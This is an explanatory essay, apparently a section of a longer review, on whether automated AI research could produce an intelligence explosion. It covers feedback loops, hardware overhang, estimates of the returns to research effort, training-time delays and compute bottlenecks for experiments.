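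*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise discusses progress in AI capabilities separately from a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion". Evidence about one can be poor evidence about another. Slow house-building, for example, is a good reason to doubt that superhuman AI would quickly end a housing shortage, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI could write better training algorithms.

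### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what an intelligence explosion would depend on. It divides AI development into three feedback loops and estimates how long each takes and how much each could eventually increase *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

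| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading system | About 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | A further 10⁶ times |
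| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories, using robots | Years to build a new chip factory | A further 10⁵ times on Earth, and another 10⁹ with all the sun's energy |

The chip technology loop improves the quality of chips, and the chip production loop increases their number. In a *software* intelligence explosion, AI-driven software improvements are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. An *AI-technology* explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a *full-stack* explosion needs AI to increase chip production as well.

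These types correspond fairly well to the degrees of physical involvement. A software explosion uses existing hardware, an AI-technology explosion relies on people and existing factories to make what AI designs, and a full-stack explosion uses robots. Davidson and colleagues call chip technology "virtual" because AI would do only the thinking, though they also say that hardware experiments must take place in the physical world. The scheme doesn't account very well for the possibility that people might build many more chip factories because AI has made them so profitable, which would increase the quantity of chips without any robots.

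Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research is harder to automate because the tasks are more varied and more of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside AI companies. They expect chip production to come last, since it involves physical work all along the supply chain and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

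The delays in the table are rough averages. Changes made after the main training run take far less than three months, and some might take a day to implement and test. A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes much longer. Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many chips as already exist would take around a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. A developer could get enough new chips for its largest training runs sooner by giving those runs a larger share of them. All of these delays might shrink as AI improves the technology.

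A fully automated loop can still slow down, so Davidson and colleagues also estimate how likely each explosion is to accelerate once AI does all the relevant work. They give about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. The last figure is high because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many new robots and factories, even without better robots. These estimates ignore regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

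In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. If that continued, the software loop could add up to about four more such jumps, and chip technology another two. Chip production would add between two and five, depending on how much of the sun's energy people or machines managed to use.

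The outcome depends on how far software improves before its progress slows. In a "rapid" scenario, better software raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens delays in chip technology and production before progress noticeably slows. In a "bumpy" scenario, an early software explosion fades and growth picks up again later. A "gradual" scenario starts slowly and eventually becomes very fast. Davidson and colleagues think researchers have neglected the bumpy and gradual scenarios, in which AI becomes far better than people only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

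The amount of physical work an intelligence explosion requires also affects who would control it. Whoever owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company in the United States, would control a software explosion. An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which host much of the chip supply chain. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mining, construction and energy, so it might favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China or Saudi Arabia.

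### Objections to the estimates

In online discussions of the paper, one reader pointed out that "months" is too short for some chip technology, since improvements to ASML's chip-making machines often require new factories. This is fairly important because it means that part of the chip technology loop takes about as long as chip production. Another objection was that a full-stack explosion might look more like AI labour expanding the whole economy than like robots concentrating on chips, and would at least need more energy. The authors agreed with both objections.

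The software estimate, a factor of 10¹³ (ten trillion), drew the most doubt. One reader found it implausible. One author replied that a factor of about 10⁵ would come from matching the efficiency of human learning and the other 10⁸ from surpassing it. The reader thought evolution had already made learning in early childhood very efficient, which would leave less to gain. Nobody has evidence that settles this. Even if the estimate were ten million times too high, however, there would still be room for the millionfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues require for their rapid scenario.

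The software limit is also hard to express as a single factor, because some algorithms give larger speedups on larger problems. If one method takes *n*² steps and a better one takes *n*, the speedup is a thousandfold when *n* is a thousand and a millionfold when *n* is a million. Any single number therefore depends on which problems one averages over.

Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) posted their paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, OscarD, objected that its limits are very different kinds of estimate. We know the sun's energy output, which limits chip production, quite precisely, but he considered the limits on software and chip technology "super speculative". He also found the paper's definition of acceleration incomplete, because it requires each jump in capability to take less time than the last but doesn't specify how many jumps must do so. He would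 rather estimate how high effective compute goes before progress falls back below its 2025 pace, and how long that takes. His measures seem more useful, since progress could be extremely fast even while it is slowing down.

The final disagreement is about how fast AI progress could become. Davidson and colleagues think it might conceivably become 100 times as fast as it has been recently, with effective compute doubling every day or so. As a proof of concept for chip production, they cite fruit flies, whose population, and so their total number of brains, can double in days. OscarD contrasted this with a scenario in which AI speeds up research a millionfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write that scenario, replied that the flies show growth could be at least that fast but don't set an upper limit. He added that the hundredfold figure is relative to today's progress, while the millionfold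 figure is relative to how fast humans alone could do the research at the same future date. The paper allows that progress might speed up more than a hundredfold, so Kokotajlo's objection is mainly to treating that figure as a maximum.

### Why spare hardware matters

The progress a software explosion could make before anyone built more chips depends partly on how many chips existed when it began. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from several AI researchers' argument that computers as powerful as the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will follow within about two more decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually replied that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each view would imply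 about the speed of an explosion.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of joint work, links the speed of an intelligence explosion to whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first human-level AI about as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The AI will take up most of that computer, leaving little room for extra copies, so the explosion will at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If it is software, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will be a *hardware overhang*, meaning much more computing power than one human-level AI needs. The developer could immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, made a similar point about speed.

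Suppose a project's budget buys twice as much computing power every two years. If the right program arrives twenty years after the project could first afford to run one copy of it, the project can run 1,024 copies. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth explosion.

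He argued from history that software could be the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that the necessary insights come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Progress since then has depended on both hardware and software. For recent years, Davidson and colleagues use growth rates of 4.2-fold a year for AI development compute and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency.

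The overhang could be large even though leading developers already spend enormous sums on chips, because modern neural networks need far more compute to train than to run. The chips that trained one can afterwards run a great many copies. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning would predict a small overhang, but it assumes that the first human-level AI would nearly fill the computer it ran on. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and took about as much compute to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But the chips are already in use, and a developer that used them all for AI researchers would have none left for serving customers, training new systems, or running the experiments those researchers proposed.

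## Could software keep improving itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips?

A software-driven intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating on the same chips. A developer that could run millions of automated researchers would presumably make faster progress than one with a few thousand people, but that progress might then slow down as good ideas ran out.

Most of the argument that software could keep improving itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips comes from two papers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote the first, a Forethought paper on automating AI research published in March 2025. Chan and colleagues published the second in September 2026, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research. Eth and Davidson are also among the 22, so the papers are not independent.

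### How many researchers fit on the chips

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If that many tokens equal one researcher's working day, OpenAI's daily total is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The right number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

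The 500,000 tokens include everything the models wrote in a working day, good or bad, so the figure doesn't show that today's models can do a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues ask how many experts the chips could support if AI systems reached expert level while needing about as much computing power to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson describe how that assumption could fail. The first systems to match human experts might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, no more than leading companies already employ.

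Such a shortage might not last long, because running costs have fallen very quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of a given level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial part comes from better software.

Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that full automation would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. The six months is a compromise between two measurements for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of fixed ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

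### Why progress could speed up or fade

Eth and Davidson illustrate what might happen after that jump by imagining an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. But the easiest ideas have already been found, so the next doubling takes more than two papers.

Suppose one copy of an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of research makes the software efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes half as long again as the last, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two copies finish it in a month and a half. If the research needed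 keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory an endless series of doublings would be over in eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

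Chan and colleagues put the same reasoning into an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. (The ^ sign means "to the power of".) The exponent λ, lambda, describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, beta, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

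growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as software improves. Full automation changes this, because the researchers are themselves software. If they need half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting that into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, and if λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Good's argument lacked a premise about the size of successive gains. This condition supplies one, and people can at least try to measure it. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

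The step from *A* to *E* is the weakest part of the derivation. It works well if better software takes less compute to run, because a developer can then run proportionally more copies. But if better software makes training more efficient, the result is a more capable system rather than more systems. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

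Ord points out that when *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That seems right if the copies can already do every part of the job, but otherwise extra copies may add very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which some tasks still need people. As technology improves in that model, research capacity eventually grows at the rate of effective compute or the rate at which the shrinking share of human-only tasks stops holding research back, whichever is slower.

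### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency.

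For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. But with λ at 0.8 and β at 1.0, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. The table gives both cases in months.

| Doubling | Length (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | Total so far | Length (λ = 0.8, β = 1.0) | Total so far |
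|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

With the lower value of *r*, the same nine doublings take more than six years. Progress is still not slow, since software is about nine times better after 17 months. Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, which together improve software capacity about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think leading AI systems may be improving at roughly that rate now, with growing hardware included. The 30-fold software improvement would come when AI systems could already do all the work of AI research.

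In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. The example reaches the tenfold mark only two months earlier, quite close to the point where the equation can no longer be realistic.

Some of the inputs are also generous. If the first doubling took six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace before full automation, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, when one would expect them to duplicate some work. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged, call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. They hope that the ratio *r* is about right even if λ and β are not. But the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as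 well as their ratio. Setting λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same also gives about 23 months, and combining that with a six-month first doubling gives about 31.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers. The 17 months could be too long or too short, and the broad result, a large acceleration within a few years, matters more than the exact figure. That result depends on *r* being above 1.

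### Estimating r from past research

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies, but nobody has yet run AI research without people, so estimates of *r* come from the history of human research. When research labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of labour. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, *r* is 2.

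Ho and Whitfill applied this idea in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a post for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for labour. For software quality, they used existing estimates of how quickly each field had become more efficient.

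They had only one average growth rate for software in each field, too little data for an ordinary statistical fit. So they started from loose assumptions about λ and β and worked out which values were consistent with the data. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent credible interval from 1.07 to 3.21, which means that *r* has a 90 per cent chance of lying in that range if the statistical model is right. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extend well below 1.

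Eth and Davidson had already collected some older estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
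| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last row comes from dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this estimate. They give image recognition the most weight because it is closest to modern AI, and its interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

Chess programs have a long record of ratings, so researchers can follow their progress over time instead of relying on one average. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes such frequent data as rare in software research. Chess is also the only field in the table with an *r* below 1. A chess program is a poor guide to a language model, but it is a little worrying that the best data give the least support for an explosion.

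Eth and Davidson then raise their estimates of *r*. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly. All three adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range allows for progress that either fades or becomes explosive.

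*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly says that the measured returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software. It considers the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of general ability.

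### Reasons to distrust the estimates

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to earlier work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, but adding every vision paper would include too much, since most have nothing to do with language. The estimate of *r* will be wrong whenever the omitted research grew at a different rate from the research counted.

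Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort inside one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of the research budget, so combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency for language models grew about threefold a year over the same period. This gave an *r* slightly below 1, at roughly 0.96, whereas counting papers had given about 1.9 for the same technology. OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower input growth and so raise *r*.

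In their figures for software progress, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak. Progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so an improvement that looks like the result of research may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues give an example from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives large gains in efficiency at high compute but fairly small gains at low compute.

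For example, suppose a new design halves the compute needed for small training runs but cuts it to a tenth for runs a thousand times larger. A developer that adopts the design and then buys a thousand times more compute will record a fivefold rise in algorithmic efficiency, even if its researchers discover nothing further. That rise would not happen on a fixed stock of chips. Some past software progress may have been like this, in which case the estimates of *r* overstate its value in a software-driven explosion. Eth and Davidson add that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing, which they could not keep doing on a fixed stock of chips.

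A model without a software feedback loop can also explain the historical record. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute leads to better algorithms. Its version of the model rules out a software-only explosion and is consistent with steady growth since 2019 in both compute and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The model assumes the link between compute and algorithms, so it doesn't refute Eth and Davidson, but it shows that past growth fits very different accounts of where better software comes from. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a lack of compute for experiments would stop an explosion, and gets opposite answers from two versions of one model.

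*r* could also be higher than the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools. A more capable system may also contribute more than many copies of a weaker one, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. But Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring the output of research as intelligence too would lower *r* again, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

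The equation also leaves out data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers were right. AI research suits this approach fairly well. But Ord suggests that even with unlimited effective compute, a system built with current methods might do badly at work that no program can score.

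Finally, *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because any given set of chips has some best possible software. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above the human level. People were merely the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. They infer that the sooner AI research is fully automated, the more room for improvement will be left. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes the distance to the limit a main input to its model, along with *r*, the initial speed-up and the diminishing returns to parallel labour.

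### Training time and work that must happen in order

Even with a high *r*, software could not improve faster than developers can put improvements to use. By the ninth doubling in the example, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks, but training a leading system takes three months or more.

Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten the training. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times more efficient, the developer could finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better system. If every run were shorter than the last, training time could approach zero. They also note that the length of a run is partly a commercial choice. When progress is very fast, a system that takes months to train may be out of date when it is ready, so developers would have a strong reason to keep runs short. Eth and Davidson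 therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Ord agrees that training could get faster but not that its length could approach zero. He calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*. Designing a better training run takes months. An AI system might rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but he expects these changes to stop producing improvements quickly if the network itself stays the same.

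Suppose the automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' example get better only when a three-month training run ends, and everything else stays the same. Software is then about 5 times better after a year, instead of 13 times, and 18 times better after 18 months, instead of about 1,900 times. Growth still accelerates, with the first three-month generation improving software by about 40 per cent and the ninth more than tripling it. Nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. With this fixed delay, software no longer becomes infinitely better in a finite time, but the growth would still deserve to be called an explosion.

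Ord considers growth of this kind, faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote, the normal outcome when *r* is high. He describes a plausible course in which growth first speeds up, as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a steady exponential, much faster than human researchers could manage, provided each generation improves on the last by the same factor. Growth later levels off as software approaches its limit.

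His analysis also makes early measurements harder to interpret. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent in some measure of AI ability would not show that the curve would approach infinity, even though the usual equation would suggest that. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates alone.

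Another limit is that some work has to be done in sequence. Ho and Whitfill observe that in the standard equation, suddenly adding an enormous number of researchers produces an enormous increase in progress almost immediately. But even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Sandberg made a similar point about computer science in 2010. Economists built the equation for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

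The economist Philip Trammell proposed a correction in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). As Ho and Whitfill describe it, how much progress extra research can produce depends on how good the software already is. In a simple formula of this type, progress is proportional to *AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the quality of the software and *R* is research effort. If *A* and *R* are both 1, the result is one-half. Raising *R* to 1,000 brings it to just under 1, so a thousandfold increase in research only roughly doubles the rate of progress, and further increases add almost nothing until the software improves.

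A limit like this would matter most when a developer first switched on millions of automated researchers. It might matter less later, because better software would raise the limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, past growth rates are enough to tell whether the feedback loop explodes. Trammell's version adds another parameter, so even a perfect estimate of *r* would not be enough. Ho and Whitfill think the correction deals with the problem but makes the model harder to estimate.

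## Would a lack of computing power for experiments stop it?

Automated researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. People usually can't work out in advance whether a change to a network's design will help, so they have to test it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training runs for its products.

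With fixed compute for experiments, ten million automated researchers could do no more of this testing than a thousand people could. They might waste less compute, but sceptics say this helps only up to a point. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow once the researchers were using every chip efficiently. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this *compute bottleneck* the best objection to a software-driven explosion, although he ultimately doesn't find it convincing.

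### How far labour can replace compute

The strength of the objection depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), and they often assume that it stays the same however much of each input there is. With equal weights on the two inputs, that gives the production function:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

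Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and output is the effective amount of research. If *K* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour rises to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + 1/200), or about 1.98. More labour shrinks the 1/200 towards zero but doesn't change the ½ that comes from compute, so output can never exceed 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

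| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999998 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | None | None |

Economists call inputs *complements* when σ is below 1 and *substitutes* when it is above 1. Only complements produce a ceiling. But the two cases give fairly similar results at first, so a company that had increased its research labour tenfold would find it hard to tell from its own progress which case applied.

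Epoch AI based its version of the objection on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.7 limits research to about five times its starting pace. Davidson reports that economic estimates in general imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Research would still be limited at the top of that range, but it would make a year's progress at today's pace in less than four days.

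A shortage of compute could also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too. In the appendix to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill show that the returns to research effort, *r*, must then be multiplied by labour's share of the research budget. They put that share at about one-third, which reduces their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Davidson thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion even when σ is 1, so the disagreement in that case is mostly about *r*.

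### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

A factory is a doubtful guide to an AI company, and Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assume that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, that better software lets the same chips run more copies of it, and that the supply of chips doesn't change. Two conditions must then hold for an explosion. Labour has to be able to replace compute, and the growth in automated labour has to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In terms of λ (the returns to adding researchers at the same time) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), their results are:

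| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β, so *r* is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | λ multiplied by the weight on labour is greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0 |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If σ is below 1, compute limits the effective amount of research, so growth can keep accelerating only if better software makes further improvements *easier* to find. If improvements did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

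Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. This lets them infer the elasticity, σ, from how strongly compute per employee responds to the ratio of wages to compute prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company uses twice as much compute per employee in response, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2.

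The basic version of this calculation gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that a doubling of the price ratio goes with about six times as much compute per employee. If so, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips for experiments would not necessarily prevent an explosion.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must get larger as a company's largest models do. It therefore divides research compute by the compute used to train the leading models, which gives roughly the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments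 also rises.

Both versions start from the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. Suppose the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment of fixed size then costs half as much, but one that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute costs five times as much. In the first version, companies bought much more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if compute could replace staff. In the second, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

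Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. The basic estimate is 1.49 for the years since 2020, with a standard error of about 0.67, and a different way of calculating compute prices reduces it to 0.89. They call such results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold. The difference may be small in practice, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 270 times the starting pace.

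The second estimate has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 90 per cent figure for OpenAI in the same year implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over time.

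There is some reason to distrust the basic version more, even though it has better data. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The size of a useful experiment matters so much because companies have enough compute for very few large ones. A company with as much compute for research as for training its best model can run one full-sized experiment, or 1,000 experiments if researchers can learn the same thing from runs a thousandth of the size.

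Davidson expects automated researchers to rely on smaller and smaller experiments. Sceptics answer that a method may work in a small network but fail in a large one, or help little until the network is large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Researchers who ran only small experiments would have underestimated many of those advances, though by trying several small sizes they might have noticed that the benefit grew with size.

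Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. Researchers already use *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the performance of much larger ones, and further research might improve these predictions. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether they must.

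Experiments also have to keep getting smaller. If researchers learned to work at a thousandth of full size but got no further, they could run a thousand times as many experiments but would eventually hit a limit again. Whitfill and Wu's formula assumes that this fraction is fixed, and they give the example of AI systems that are no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. Systems that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep increasing the number of useful experiments they could run on the same chips.

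Davidson next replies that experiments need less compute as software improves. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a network of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on networks of that ability. They can also run twice as many automated researchers if the compute needed to run each one halves too. When both inputs double, the output of the production function above doubles, whatever the value of σ. The bottleneck then disappears, and an explosion requires only that *r* is above 1.

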